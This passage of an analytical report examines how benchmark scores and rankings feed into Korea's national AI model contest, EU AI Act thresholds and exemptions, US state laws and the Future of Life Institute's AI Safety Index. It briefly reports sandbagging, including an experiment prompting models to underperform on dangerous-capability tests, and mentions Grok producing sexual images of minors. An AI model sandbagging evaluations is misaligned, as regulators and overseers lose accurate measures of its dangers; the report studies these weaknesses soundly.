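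Some of the arguments against Motif were also weaker than they sounded. Critics pointed out that it came last on the NIA tests, which cover Korean, while the index is only in English. But Motif's raw NIA total was 702.8, close to LG's 705.8. The raw NIA scores also put Upstage ahead of SK Telecom, but the converted scores reversed their order. Kim doesn't explain the reversal, though the 0.1-point difference was too small to affect who advanced.

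### Users who knew whose model it was

The user ratings hurt Motif more than any other part of the evaluation. On the five-point scale, the executives gave it an average of 2.8 and the public gave it 2.9, while both groups gave LG about 3.8. With 185 people rating each model, a gap of nearly a point is very unlikely to be sampling error. The users knew which company had made each model, though, so bias could still explain the gap.

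Motif argued that ordinary people may favour a famous conglomerate over a start-up they have never heard of. To survive, it needed about 0.64 points more from both groups on the five-point scale, so prejudice would have had to account for about two-thirds of its gap to LG, which seems a lot. Upstage is also a start-up, and it averaged 3.6 with both groups, only slightly below the large companies. But Upstage may be better known than Motif, and only a blind test could show how much the companies' names affected the scores.

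The ministry had considered blind testing and rejected it. According to 이 (2026), in *독파모 3차 평가 '블라인드' 전환하나…인프라 확보 착수*, officials thought users could identify a model through their prompts even with its name removed. This is a real difficulty, and Arena voters may also be tempted to identify models this way. But even if some users succeed, blind testing should still reduce the influence of brand on the others.

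The executives tried each model on a website that its own team had built, so a slow or confusing site could also have biased the ratings against a good model. Park Seung-hee, a vice president at Nara Knowledge Information, suggested recording exactly which model version and surrounding system the users tested, so that others could repeat the evaluation. The columnist who had defended the scoring wanted the ministry to measure usability through reproducible figures such as response times and running costs. 서 (2026) reports both proposals in *독파모 3차 평가 어떻게…전문가들 "벤치마크 다변화·사용성 구체화" 제언*.

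### The appeal

Motif at first accepted its elimination but filed an objection nine days later. Lee (2026), in *Motif challenges national AI model project after elimination*, reports that the company wanted a reassessment but did not seek a place in the next round. It also asked for the detailed scores, the experts' reasons and an explanation of how the users had tested the models.

The ministry released all the scores that night, after the other teams agreed. It had previously given only category leaders and averages, saying it wanted to avoid harming companies. The full scores made Motif's defeat look more clear-cut, since Motif had come last in four of the five parts, but they also let outsiders check the arithmetic for the first time. Motif then questioned the choice of experts. Rival teams accused it of changing its complaint, although one agreed that nobody could tell how the ministry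 had picked the experts or how they had decided their marks.

On 10 September the agency running the project dismissed the objection. 김 (2026), in *모티프 독파모 이의제기 기각…정부, 구체적 사유는 추후 설명*, writes that the notice reportedly gave no specific reasons and that the ministry promised to explain them to Motif separately. An official had said beforehand that the review would focus on whether the procedure was fair, so it was unlikely to reopen the question of which model was better.

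### A foreign index as evidence of success

The ministry had commissioned Artificial Analysis to test the four models, according to iNews24. It added the index in the second round because of its international credibility. LG had led January's benchmarks with 33.6 points out of 40, but came last of the four on the index in August. The teams had built new models in between, so the two results don't show how much of LG's fall was due to the change of tests.

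Motif relied on the index as its main evidence of success. The day before the decision, Kim (2026) wrote in *Motif Ranks First in 'AA' Category in Dokpamo's Second Evaluation* that Motif would probably advance. Motif led Upstage by ten points, a gap much too large to be noise. The ministry eliminated Motif under its own formula, but still used the index to show that the project was working, praising Motif for building the highest-scoring model from outside the United States and China.

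There are good reasons not to let such an index decide the contest alone. The columnist who defended the scoring warned that teams would spend the national budget on climbing a San Francisco company's leaderboard. Less than three weeks after the result, Artificial Analysis replaced the version of the index used in the contest.

Some of the pressure he described may already exist. AfterQuery, an American company that sells training data, announced that it had been Motif 3's only data partner. It also offered to raise other teams' scores on particular benchmarks, according to industry sources in 서 (2026), in *[단독] 과기정통부, '벤치맥싱' 논란에 독파모 3차 평가 보완 검토…"벤치마크 비중 낮춰야"*. Motif replied that the partnership was meant to improve the model's work as an agent, not just its scores.

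The ministry said Artificial Analysis had found no sign of systematic memorisation or overfitting. That makes outright copying of answers less likely, but Artificial Analysis sees only the model's output and can't check its training data. *이의 제기에 공개된 독파모 점수…참여 업체들 "이젠 모티프가 답할 차례"* (장, 김 and 이, 2026) reports that an employee of a rival company challenged Motif to publish its scores from before and after the partnership. Those scores would show how much Motif 3 improved, but new private questions would be a better check of whether the improvement extends beyond the tests.

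### What safety was worth

Safety counted only slightly in the contest. The expert panel's three headings cover strategy and technology, achievements and plans, and wider impact, and none mentions safety. The NIA tests do include it. *독파모 2차 세부 평가 공개…SKT·LG 각각 2개 분야 1위* (서, 2026) lists safety as one of seven areas, while Kim lists eight, including both "safety" and "social safety".

If the eight areas have equal weight, the two safety areas together are worth 3.75 of the contest's 100 points. The raw totals suggest that each area is scored out of 100 and that the teams averaged around 90. A team that improved from 88 to 100 in one safety area would then gain about 0.2 points overall, while raising the executives' average rating by a tenth of a point would add 0.3 points. A team trying to survive the next round therefore had more to gain from improving its website than its safeguards, unless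 its safety score was unusually low.

### The last cut

The third round, due in early 2027, will cut the three teams to two, according to 이 (2026, *모티프 이의신청 결과 통보 임박, 독파모 최종전 영향 줄까*). Science minister Bae Kyung-hoon has questioned whether a contest designed a year and a half earlier still suits a field that changes every few months, and has promised to review the scoring. The remaining teams want benchmarks to count for less. One participant warned that this would give more weight to the experts' marks, which are the hardest to check.

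Blind testing is now more likely. On 20 November the Telecommunications Technology Association, which helps run the project, reissued a tender for computing power to run a "blind" preliminary test of the models' abilities. The supplier can't be one of the competing teams or their affiliates, and must keep the test questions and model weights off the internet. The tender doesn't specify how the blinding would work, and the ministry hasn't confirmed that it will use blind testing in the final evaluation.

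Noise could matter much more in this round than it did in August. Upstage and LG placed second and third that time, 0.9 points apart, which is less than one standard error on the rough estimate above. If the final scores are that close, the choice of judges could decide which company keeps its state-funded chips.

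## Benchmarks in AI law: the EU AI Act and US state laws

South Korea used test scores to decide which companies kept their state-funded chips. In the European Union, a score can help determine which safety rules a developer has to follow, although the main criterion is the amount of computing used to train the model. California, New York and Illinois use computing power and company size, not public rankings, to decide whom their laws cover.

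The EU AI Act sets basic duties for every provider of a general-purpose model, such as documenting the model and summarising its training data. Providers of models with "systemic risk" must also test them for dangers, reduce the risks, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

### How a model comes to carry systemic risk

Under the Act, a model carries systemic risk if it has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. This standard is relative, like a rank. The Commission expects the required level to rise as the best models improve.

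In practice the classification usually starts from computing power. The text published on the European Commission's *Article 51* page, consolidated on 27 July 2026, presumes high-impact capabilities when training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, the basic calculations that chips perform. A common approximation for the total is

training operations ≈ 6 × number of parameters × number of training tokens.

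A model with 100 billion parameters would therefore cross the threshold after training on about 17 trillion tokens. A developer can calculate this before training begins, but can't do the same for a test score. The developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of knowing that a model will cross the threshold.

According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, a provider can dispute the presumption by arguing that its model is less capable than the most advanced ones despite the computing it used. The Commission expects the provider to support this with actual or forecast benchmark results, and doesn't accept safeguards as a reason for exemption. The provider bears the burden of proof, and the extra duties apply while the Commission considers the argument, so an ambiguous score leaves the model under the stricter rules.

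The Commission can also designate a model below the computing threshold. Annex XIII of the Act, reprinted in Mishcon de Reya's *Annex 13 Criteria for the Designation of General-Purpose AI models*, lists the criteria the Commission must consider. These include the number of parameters, the training data, the computing used, benchmarks and other evaluations of capability, the kinds of input and output the model handles, and how many business and individual users it has. The annex sets no pass mark and gives benchmarks no fixed weight, so a small difference in scores is unlikely to settle a designation by itself.

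Article 51 also lets the Commission add benchmarks and change the computing threshold through delegated acts, which are detailed rules it adopts under powers the Act gives it. The July text still has the original threshold and names no benchmark. According to a recital, one of the explanatory passages at the start of the Act, any benchmarks the Commission chooses should be "strong predictors" of a model's generality, capabilities and systemic risk (as reprinted by Mishcon de Reya).

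These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission has been able to enforce them since 2 August 2026. Models already on the market when the duties began have until 2 August 2027 to comply. Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* that the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to them and fine providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the Commission's AI Office, which supervises these models, sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August.

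### Comparison with a model already judged safe

Most of the detail is in the Code of Practice, a set of voluntary commitments that providers can use to show they comply with the Act. Under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, published in July 2025, a provider can skip some of the work if its model is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model.

The reference model must either have been on the market before the Code came out or have gone through a full risk assessment, with a report to the AI Office. The developer also needs detailed knowledge of the model's design, capabilities and safeguards. The Code assumes developers have this knowledge of their own models, but for anyone else's they generally need all the information required for a full assessment, including the weights. A public leaderboard comparison with a rival's closed model therefore isn't enough.

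The developer must then show, for each type of risk, that

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause harm;
- the new model's scores on light-weight benchmarks, for both general and risk-specific abilities, are all lower than or equal to the reference model's, "within a negligible margin of error"; and
- no known difference in capabilities, behaviour or safeguards would materially increase the risk.

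If the model qualifies, the developer doesn't need independent outside evaluators to test it for that risk, and doesn't have to give outsiders free access for testing after release. It also doesn't have to publish a summary of its report on the model. If the model qualifies for every identified risk, the developer doesn't have to update that report every six months either. It still has to run its own tests and give the AI Office its justification for the comparison.

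The shortcut helps little with the most advanced models, because a new leading model will normally outscore every available reference model. It is more likely to help with a smaller or cheaper version of an existing model.

### Two models with overlapping scores

Suppose a reference model answers 60% of the questions on a biology test correctly and a new model scores 63% on the same test, with a correlation of 0.5 between their results. The uncertainty in the 3-point lead then depends on the number of questions.

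| Questions | 95% interval for the new model's lead |
|---|---|
| 100 | −6.5 to +12.5 points |
| 200 | −3.7 to +9.7 points |
| 2,000 | +0.9 to +5.1 points |

With 200 questions, the two models' separate intervals overlap heavily and the difference isn't statistically significant. But the data are also compatible with the new model being almost 10 points better at biology, which could matter a great deal if the test measures knowledge useful for making weapons. A developer might overlook this possibility by concluding that the scores are equal within the margin of error.

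Treating every statistically insignificant difference as equality would also reward poor testing. The developer would pass with 100 or 200 questions and fail with 2,000, although the lead was 3 points each time. With only 20 questions, the developer could pass even if the lead were 15 points.

Medical researchers handle this problem by deciding in advance how large a difference would be harmless, then checking that the whole interval stays within that limit. If the limit here were 2 points and both models scored exactly 60%, the developer would need about 2,300 questions to rule out a larger lead. That is a lot for a "light-weight" benchmark, though running each question several times would reduce the number needed.

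The Code's wording fits this stricter approach better. The margin of error must be "negligible", and developers must add a sufficiently wide safety margin for measurement errors. But the Code gives no number for either, and it lets developers disregard minor increases in capability that don't materially increase the risk, so two careful companies could reach different conclusions from the same scores.

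The exemption also requires the new model's score to be lower or equal on every test. If two equally capable models took six independent tests, the new one would score lower on all six only once in 64 times, ignoring ties. Some allowance for noise is therefore necessary, or the exemption would almost never apply to an equally capable model.

A developer with several reference models could compare the new model with whichever one's score was most inflated by chance. It might also try to use each exempted model as the reference for the next, so that five successive 3-point increases added up to 15 points. The Code seems to rule out the second tactic, because a reference model released since the Code must have completed the full assessment, and an exempted model has skipped parts of it. The Code would be clearer if it prohibited this explicitly.

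### Exemptions for lower scores

Developers usually want high scores, but here a low score can save them work. This gives them a reason to sandbag, or deliberately make a model do worse on a test. To prevent this, the Code requires developers to bring out a model's full abilities at least as well as a relevant attacker could. They must also give the AI Office at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation, and more if it asks.

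Another exemption comes closer to using a rank. A developer doesn't have to follow the Code's security commitment for a model that is less capable than at least one open-weight model, presumably because a thief gains little by stealing a model when a better one is free to download.

The Code doesn't specify which tests show that a model is inferior, or how to judge a model that is better at some tasks and worse at others. The choice of test could determine whether a model counts as inferior. The October 2026 revision of the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index widened the gap between the leader and the best open-weight model from 3 points to 12. A closed model 7 points behind the leader in both versions would rank below the best open-weight model in the old version and above it in the new one. If the AI Office accepted the index as evidence, the developer could gain or lose the exemption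 without changing its model.

Test scores can also determine whether a developer may release a model. Under the Code, developers define their own risk tiers based on measurable capabilities and explain which safeguards each tier requires. The tiers include a safety margin for weaknesses in the tests. A model that reaches a new tier may need stronger safeguards before release. Martino Lena (2026), in *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*, argues that providers still partly decide what counts as safe and when to stop testing, and proposes a public taxonomy to make those choices visible.

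The Code mentions public leaderboards only once, as one of 11 examples of how developers could monitor a model after release. A model's leaderboard rank has no automatic consequences.

### What the review of benchmarks found

The most extensive warning about using benchmarks in regulation came from researchers at the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's scientific service. *Can We Trust AI Benchmarks?*, by Eriksson, Purificato and colleagues, reviewed about 110 publications from 2014 to 2024 that criticised benchmarks. They presented the review at the 2025 AIES conference on AI and ethics. The paper states that its views are not the Commission's official position.

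They sorted the problems into nine groups, including poor documentation, narrow coverage, commercial pressure, gaming and tests that become too easy. Some of the examples concern noise. One study of 24 leading language-model benchmarks found that only four came with scripts for reproducing the results, and no more than ten involved repeated evaluations or reported statistical significance.

Adding more questions to a test would not fix other problems. A model that seemed good at recognising collapsed lungs in X-rays had learned to spot the chest drains that doctors use to treat them. Its performance fell by over 20% on images without drains. GPT-4 regularly solved easy programming problems published before 5 September 2021 but none of the later ones tested, which suggests that it had memorised the answers.

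The findings on safety tests are more worrying for lawmakers. Researchers found that scores on many safety tests rise with general capability, so a company can present a smarter model as a safer one. In a separate experiment, researchers prompted GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus to do badly on tests of dangerous abilities while maintaining their scores on tests of harmless ones. A regulator that relied on those tests could have exempted a dangerous model from its rules.

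Eriksson and colleagues conclude that benchmarks are "ill-suited to single-handedly (or primarily)" provide the assurances policymakers want. They recommend common methods for judging whether a benchmark is trustworthy, and say that regulators don't necessarily need standard benchmarks. Their review can't show how common each failing is, because they looked for critical papers and followed citations from one to the next. But the collection of failures is useful to regulators, who need to know how a test can fail before giving it legal force.

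*Bench-2-CoP* (Prandi, Suriani and colleagues, 2025) notes that established benchmarks were not designed to measure the systemic risks covered by the Code. COMPL-AI, led by ETH Zurich, the Bulgarian institute INSAIT and the company LatticeFlow, scores language models against technical requirements that its researchers derived from the Act. A high COMPL-AI score doesn't make a model legally compliant. According to Eriksson and colleagues, the COMPL-AI researchers found existing safety and ethics benchmarks often "simplistic and brittle". Tests for corrigibility, a model's willingness to accept correction, were practically missing, so a ranking built from available tests would barely measure it.

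### The Commission's work since then

The Commission hasn't made any of these rankings a legal threshold, but it has looked for better ways to measure capability. In October 2025 its Joint Research Centre released six outside studies, which also informed the Commission's guidelines on the Act (Joint Research Centre, 2025).

One of them, in the *Collection of External Scientific Studies on General-Purpose AI Models*, proposes combining several benchmarks into a single measure of capability. It uses principal component analysis, a method that finds the weighted combination of scores along which models differ most:

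capability = w₁ × score₁ + w₂ × score₂ + … + wₙ × scoreₙ.

A model would count as having high-impact capabilities if the total reached a threshold based on a reference model. The regulator would choose the reference model, taking law and policy into account.

Combining tests reduces the noise from any one of them, but a rule based on specific tests could quickly go out of date. In 2026, Artificial Analysis dropped two of the tests suggested in the study, MMLU-Pro and GPQA Diamond, from its index.

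Another of the studies, *The Role of AI Safety Benchmarks in Evaluating Systemic Risks*, proposes using safety tests alongside capability thresholds. The tests would help distinguish a capable model with strong safeguards from an equally capable one without them. But the study describes safety benchmarks as still in development, so the Commission would have no finished set to adopt.

The final Code addresses several of the review's criticisms, although it came out before the conference and the review may not have been the reason. To make test results reliable, the Code suggests large enough samples, significance checks, repeated runs and steps to keep test questions out of training data. These standards are higher than those of most public leaderboards. Comparing companies is still difficult. GovAI's *Managing Biological Risks from General-Purpose AI Models under the EU AI Act* finds that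 companies' biological risk tests differ in methods, baselines and reporting formats, so a regulator can't simply rank the results.

In the European Commission's *Call for participants*, the AI Office also asked experts for advice on embedded evaluations of systemic-risk models. Its staff or contractors could remove some of those differences by running the same tests on several companies' models.

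### What triggers the state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, covers developers that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU threshold. The heaviest duties apply to those that also had more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. New York amended its RAISE Act to resemble California's law, with the same two thresholds. Illinois's SB 315 also targets large frontier developers.

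| Law | Main requirements | In force from |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Published safety framework, incident reports within 15 days, whistleblower protections | January 2026 |
| New York RAISE Act | Published safety framework, incident reports within 72 hours | January 2027 |
| Illinois SB 315 | Similar duties, plus annual independent audits from 2028 | January 2027 |

The law firm Morrison Foerster, in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), calls the Illinois law the first state law to require such audits.

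Under these laws, a company's duties don't change when its model moves up or down a leaderboard. A wealthy company with a mediocre model can face all of the duties, while a start-up with a better model can face fewer. Revenue is a poor measure of how dangerous a model is, but it shows whether a company can afford to comply, and accountants can measure it far more precisely than researchers can measure capability.

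Benchmark scores still matter indirectly. In California, a large developer must publish a framework explaining how it decides whether a model has reached a dangerous level of capability, and the state can fine it up to $1 million for breaking that framework. If a developer promises extra protection for any model scoring above 50% on a certain test, the difference between 49% and 51% can change what the law requires of it. A developer can avoid this by making less specific promises, which makes the law harder to enforce. Both California and the federal purchasing rules rely on companies' own tests, but California requires developers to publish their framework and follow it.

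### Whether law should follow scores or computing power

DeepSeek's V3.1 is a good argument for using scores, because a threshold based on computing alone would have missed it. It is an updated version of V3, whose technical report gives 37 billion active parameters (the ones the model uses for each token) and 14.8 trillion training tokens. By the approximation above, training V3 took about 3.3 × 10^24 operations, a third of the EU threshold and 3% of the American one. Yet V3.1 beat Anthropic's Opus 4 on three of eight benchmarks in CAISI's tests. The experts who led the drafting of the Code's safety chapter had named Opus 4 as an example of the most advanced models.

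The same threshold can also cover too many models. In a statement published with the European Commission's safety chapter, those experts said they had written the chapter for about 5 to 15 providers, but cited estimates that hundreds of models would exceed 10^25 operations within a few years. Many would no longer be near the frontier. The experts suggested raising the threshold, considering measures of capability and making it easier for providers to contest their classification.

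Computing power has practical advantages, though. *Key concerns with the General-Purpose AI Guidelines under the EU AI Act*, a paper in the German parliament's lobbying register, supports using it for now because companies can track it easily. It warns that relying entirely on benchmarks would leave companies without legal certainty, because tests become too easy and go out of use. It still asks for an optional capability-based alternative. Providers would benefit from a second way out of the rules, but the argument about short-lived tests is sound.

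A strict score threshold would also misclassify some models by chance. A model whose true ability is one standard error below the threshold has about a 16% chance of scoring above it on a single test. A developer allowed to repeat the test and report the lowest score could escape regulation even if its model's true ability is above the threshold. Adding questions to the test would reduce chance errors, but only rules about who runs the test and which results count can prevent selective reporting.

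The EU classifies models first by computing power and uses test results for exceptions, which avoids the worst of both problems. Noise then matters mainly in disputed cases, where officials can ask for more tests before they exempt a model. The Code's reference-model shortcut is more vulnerable, because a developer can use its own light-weight tests to avoid an independent evaluation that might have revealed errors in those tests.

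## The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index

California and the EU want AI developers to explain how they manage dangerous capabilities, but neither ranks the companies on their answers. The Future of Life Institute, a US nonprofit that also campaigns on AI safety, ranks them twice a year in its AI Safety Index. Axios' *AI firms flunk existential risk planning, new report finds* (2025) notes that the institute has warned about runaway AI for years, and in March 2023 it published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training their most powerful systems for six months.

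### How letter grades become a score

For the Summer 2026 edition, published on 7 July, the institute's staff collected evidence on nine companies up to 3 June. They used company policies, technical documents, research, news reports and a 35-question survey, which five companies answered. They sorted the evidence under 37 indicators in six domains. Information Sharing has ten indicators, Current Harms nine and Risk Assessment six. Safety Frameworks, Existential Safety, and Governance and Accountability have four each.

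Seven reviewers then gave each company a letter grade in each domain. The Future of Life Institute gave them a description of each grade. In Risk Assessment, for example, an A calls for comprehensive, state-of-the-art testing with independent review, while an F means no credible assessment. Reviewers graded only the domains that suited their expertise. They also decided how much weight to give each indicator, so one reviewer could base a Current Harms grade mainly on test results and another mainly on lawsuits.

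The letters convert to numbers on the American grade-point scale, which runs from 4.3 for an A+ through 2.0 for a C and 0.7 for a D- to 0 for an F. The rest is plain averaging:

domain score = average of the reviewers' grades in that domain

overall score = average of the six domain scores.

The institute keeps each reviewer's grades confidential. This protects reviewers from pressure, but outsiders cannot calculate how much the reviewers disagreed and therefore cannot put a margin of error on the scores.

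The institute chose which companies to grade partly by their place on Arena's leaderboard of 11 April. It also considered each company's continued investment in advanced models and its region. DeepSeek had no model in the top ten at the time, but the institute kept it for one more edition. Since the other criteria can keep a company in, a few points of noise on Arena probably made little difference to the list. But a company that is left out avoids a possible F. Moonshot, whose Kimi K3 led Arena's web development ranking in July, has no grade.

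### Which places the scores can separate

The table shows the overall scores from three editions. The earlier figures come from the Future of Life Institute's Summer 2025 scorecard and *AI Safety Index Winter 2025* (2025). The Summer scorecard lists Z.ai under its old name, Zhipu AI.

| Company | Summer 2025 | Winter 2025 | Summer 2026 | Latest grade | Place, winter to summer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
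| Anthropic | 2.64 | 2.67 | 2.66 | C+ | 1 → 1 |
| OpenAI | 2.10 | 2.31 | 2.28 | C | 2 → 2 |
| Google DeepMind | 1.76 | 2.08 | 2.01 | C | 3 → 3 |
| Meta | 1.06 | 1.10 | 1.32 | D+ | 6 → 4 |
| Z.ai | 0.62 | 1.12 | 0.88 | D- | 5 → 5 |
| Alibaba Cloud | – | 0.98 | 0.87 | D- | 8 → 6 |
| xAI | 1.23 | 1.17 | 0.65 | F | 4 → 7 |
| DeepSeek | 0.37 | 1.02 | 0.47 | F | 7 → 8 |
| Mistral | – | – | 0.33 | F | new → 9 |

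Z.ai is ahead of Alibaba by 0.01. If five reviewers grade a domain and one of them changes a grade by one step, usually 0.3, the overall score moves by

0.3 / (5 × 6) = 0.01.

One reviewer's choice between a D and a D+ could therefore have put Z.ai and Alibaba level. A single step can have a larger effect near the bottom of the scale, because going from an F to a D- is worth 0.7 and moves the overall score by 0.023. Z.ai is ahead only because of decimals that the published letter grades don't show. Those grades favour Alibaba, which matches Z.ai in five domains and gets a D- to Z.ai's F in Governance and Accountability.

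The gap between Anthropic and Mistral is 2.33, too large for any plausible disagreement among reviewers to erase. Erasing it would require the reviewers to have misjudged one company relative to the other by an average of more than two full letter grades across all six domains.

Only a rough estimate is possible for the gaps in between. Suppose five reviewers grade each of the six domains, and their grades for the same company have a standard deviation of 0.7, or about two grade steps. If their errors are independent, the standard error is 0.7/√30, or about 0.13, for one company's overall score and about 0.18 for the gap between two companies. A lead would then have to be at least about 0.35 to be significant at the usual 95% level.

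Google DeepMind's 0.69 lead over Meta easily exceeds the required lead, as does Meta's 0.44 lead over Z.ai. Anthropic's 0.38 lead over OpenAI barely exceeds it, and OpenAI's 0.27 lead over Google DeepMind falls short. From Z.ai down, no company is clearly ahead of the next one, though Z.ai is clearly ahead of Mistral. With three reviewers per domain instead of five, the required lead would be about 0.46, and Anthropic's first place would no longer be secure on this edition alone. The same three companies have led in the same order in all three editions, which supports the ranking. But the panel hardly changed between the last two editions, so this consistency partly reflects the same people repeating the same opinion.

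OpenAI's fall from a C+ to a C is almost certainly meaningless. The institute appears to round scores down to the nearest letter grade, so a C+ requires 2.3. OpenAI had 2.31 in December and 2.28 in July, a difference equal to about three one-step changes among thirty grades. The institute's report gives OpenAI a C in the table but a C+ in the text. Rounding down fits every other overall grade, so the table is probably right. If the institute rounded the same scores to the nearest letter grade instead, OpenAI would keep its C+, Anthropic would get a B-, and neither xAI nor DeepSeek would get an F.

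### Meta's rise and xAI's fall

The institute's key findings included Meta's rise from sixth to fourth and xAI's fall from fourth to seventh. But in the winter edition, xAI, Z.ai and Meta scored within 0.07 of each other, so their order was close to arbitrary. Fortune (2025) listed the bottom five companies "in order", although only 0.19 separated the first from the last.

Meta's score rose by 0.22, or about 1.2 standard errors on the estimate above, so the improvement could be noise. Its new place is more certain, but Meta would have come fourth even with its old score of 1.10, because xAI and Z.ai both fell. Alibaba also climbed two places, even though its score fell. There is some evidence that Meta did improve, since its grades rose in four domains and the reviewers credited it with a more detailed safety framework.

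xAI lost 0.52, or about 2.9 standard errors, which is too much to put down to ordinary disagreement. New indicators can't explain it either. The institute added only two, on safety incidents and on military use, both in Current Harms, where xAI already had an F. An F covers domain scores from 0 up to 0.7, so a further fall there could have cost xAI at most 0.12 overall. For Meta the new indicators point the wrong way, because Current Harms was the only domain in which its grade fell. Anthropic's grade in that domain went up from a C+ to a B-, even though the panel criticised what it called "questionable military engagements".

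The panel gained one new member, Robert Trager of Oxford University, and otherwise stayed largely the same. If one reviewer in five graded xAI a whole letter lower in every domain than a predecessor had, xAI's overall score would drop by 0.2, less than half of the actual fall. A generally harsher panel should also have lowered the leaders' scores, but none of the top three lost more than 0.07.

xAI's grade fell from a D to an F in Governance and Accountability and from a C to a D in Information Sharing. It also skipped the institute's survey for the first time since the index began, so the reviewers had less evidence to assess. They also found "gaping holes" in its risk testing. The lower grades probably reflect both worse conduct and less disclosure, and the published scores don't separate the two.

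DeepSeek fell further, by 0.55, but lost only one place, and the institute's findings don't mention the change. Its score went from 0.37 to 1.02 and then down to 0.47 in a year. DeepSeek's safety practices are unlikely to have improved and collapsed that quickly, and the reviewers' comments on governance suggest another explanation. For DeepSeek, Z.ai and Mistral, some reviewers found "not much to evaluate", while others gave weight to the absence of reported retaliation against whistleblowers. When there is almost no evidence, the grade depends on how a reviewer treats missing evidence, so the lowest scores are probably noisier than the estimate above assumes.

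### The safety tests behind one grade

Four of the nine Current Harms indicators are collections of safety benchmarks. Stanford's HELM Safety combines five tests, most of which check how a model handles harmful requests. AIR-Bench, also from Stanford, measures the share of 5,694 prohibited requests that a model refuses. TrustLLM covers truthfulness, fairness, privacy and other qualities. The Center for AI Safety, a US nonprofit, has a dashboard that includes tests of whether a model lies under pressure and whether attackers can hijack it.

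| Company | HELM Safety | AIR-Bench | TrustLLM | Center for AI Safety (lower is better) | Current Harms grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 0.96 | 0.86 | 0.62 | 34.8 | B- |
| OpenAI | 0.97 | 0.93 | 0.58 | 42.3 | C |
| Google DeepMind | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 57.7 | C |
| Z.ai | 0.81 | 0.94 | 0.58 | 54.5 | C- |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.98 | 0.86 | 0.60 | 56.3 | C- |
| DeepSeek | 0.80 | 0.78 | 0.57 | 60.2 | D- |
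| Meta | – | – | – | – | D- |
| xAI | 0.87 | 0.77 | 0.57 | 47.1 | F |
| Mistral | 0.67 | 0.40 | 0.50 | 69.3 | F |

xAI equalled Google on three of the four averages and beat it on the last, yet xAI got an F and Google a C. The reviewers evidently gave more weight to events, including reports that xAI's Grok had produced sexual images of minors. That is defensible, since a model's record in the world matters more than its test scores. It also means that sampling noise in the benchmarks matters much less to this grade than the reviewers' choice of weights.

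Some of the benchmark figures look wrong. Google's Gemini scored 0.00 on BBQ, a social bias test in HELM Safety. Each question has three answer options, so blind guessing would get about a third right. The most likely explanation is that the test harness couldn't parse the model's answers. Gemini's published average of 0.87 excludes this result, and including it would lower the average to 0.70. Mistral's model also scored well below guessing on BBQ, at 0.14, but its average includes that result. Excluding it would raise Mistral's average from 0.67 to about 0.8, level with DeepSeek and Z.ai. On AIR-Bench, Google's average of 0.77 is below all four of the category scores it is supposed to summarise, the lowest of which is 0.81, so at least one of those numbers must be wrong.

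A good average can also hide a serious weakness. Z.ai's model refused the largest share of prohibited requests on AIR-Bench, but it scored 98.4 on the Center for AI Safety's set of hazardous virology questions, where lower is better, so it apparently answered nearly all of them. It also had the lowest score, 0.46, on a HELM test of whether a model balances caution with helpfulness. The reviewers could see these details in their grading sheets, which is one advantage of expert judgement over a formula based on averages.

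Meta's Muse Spark had no results on any of the four collections in the index's main set of safety tests, but Meta still placed fourth in the ranking.

### Credit for disclosure

The five companies that answered the survey all rank above the four that didn't. If answering were unrelated to rank, the chance of this happening would be 1 in 126. Companies that take safety seriously may be more willing to answer questions about it. But answering also helps a company directly, because it gives reviewers evidence they wouldn't otherwise have and because survey participation is one of the ten Information Sharing indicators.

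If a reviewer weights those ten indicators equally, getting an A rather than an F for answering the survey raises a company's domain score by 0.4 points. If all the reviewers do so, it raises the overall score by about 0.07 points, roughly seven times the gap between Z.ai, which answered, and Alibaba, which didn't. Companies get credit on another indicator for endorsing an October 2025 call to prohibit the development of superintelligence until scientists agree that it is safe. That indicator measures agreement with a policy position more than how a company handles its models.

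In the Safety Frameworks domain, reviewers grade published documents. The four indicators cover how a company identifies risks, whether it sets measurable thresholds for them, what it does to reduce them and who has the authority to enforce the rules. The indicators come from SaferAI, a nonprofit that publishes its own ratings of the same frameworks and gave FLI the evidence behind those ratings. FLI's reviewers did their own scoring, but agreement between the two rankings would only weakly confirm either one, because they share the same indicators and much of the evidence.

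The institute says its Current Harms domain covers demonstrated outcomes rather than commitments or processes. On that domain alone, Anthropic would still rank first, with OpenAI and Google tied behind it, so the top of the index doesn't depend on credit for commitments or processes. Meta's place does depend on that credit, since it would drop from fourth to a tie for sixth with DeepSeek, behind Z.ai and Alibaba.

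The reviewers didn't accept every document at face value. They considered Meta's whistleblowing policy reasonable but marked the company down for enforcing a non-disparagement agreement and suppressing dissent. They also credited Alibaba for openly reporting its models' tendency to misbehave, even though such information makes a model look worse. Rewarding such disclosure is good for safety because other people can act on the information.

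The institute acknowledges that companies control what they disclose, which makes poor transparency hard to distinguish from poor practice. It can't verify companies' claims, so it assumes that official reports are true. It couldn't assess how well companies protect their model weights from theft, and it warns that the index may undervalue safety culture. It treats benchmark results as a minimum standard because they miss harms such as psychosis linked to chatbots. It also accepts that letting experts choose their own weightings makes the grades less consistent. The institute doesn't estimate how much the scores would change with different reviewers, but it could publish the standard deviation of the grades in each domain without revealing who gave them.

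The grades also go out of date quickly. In early December the Future of Life Institute's home page still listed the July edition, which covers evidence only up to 3 June. OpenAI's grade therefore doesn't reflect its decision in September to hold back GPT-6.1 Astra, one of the clearest cases of a company putting safety ahead of a release.

### Three ways to report the same index

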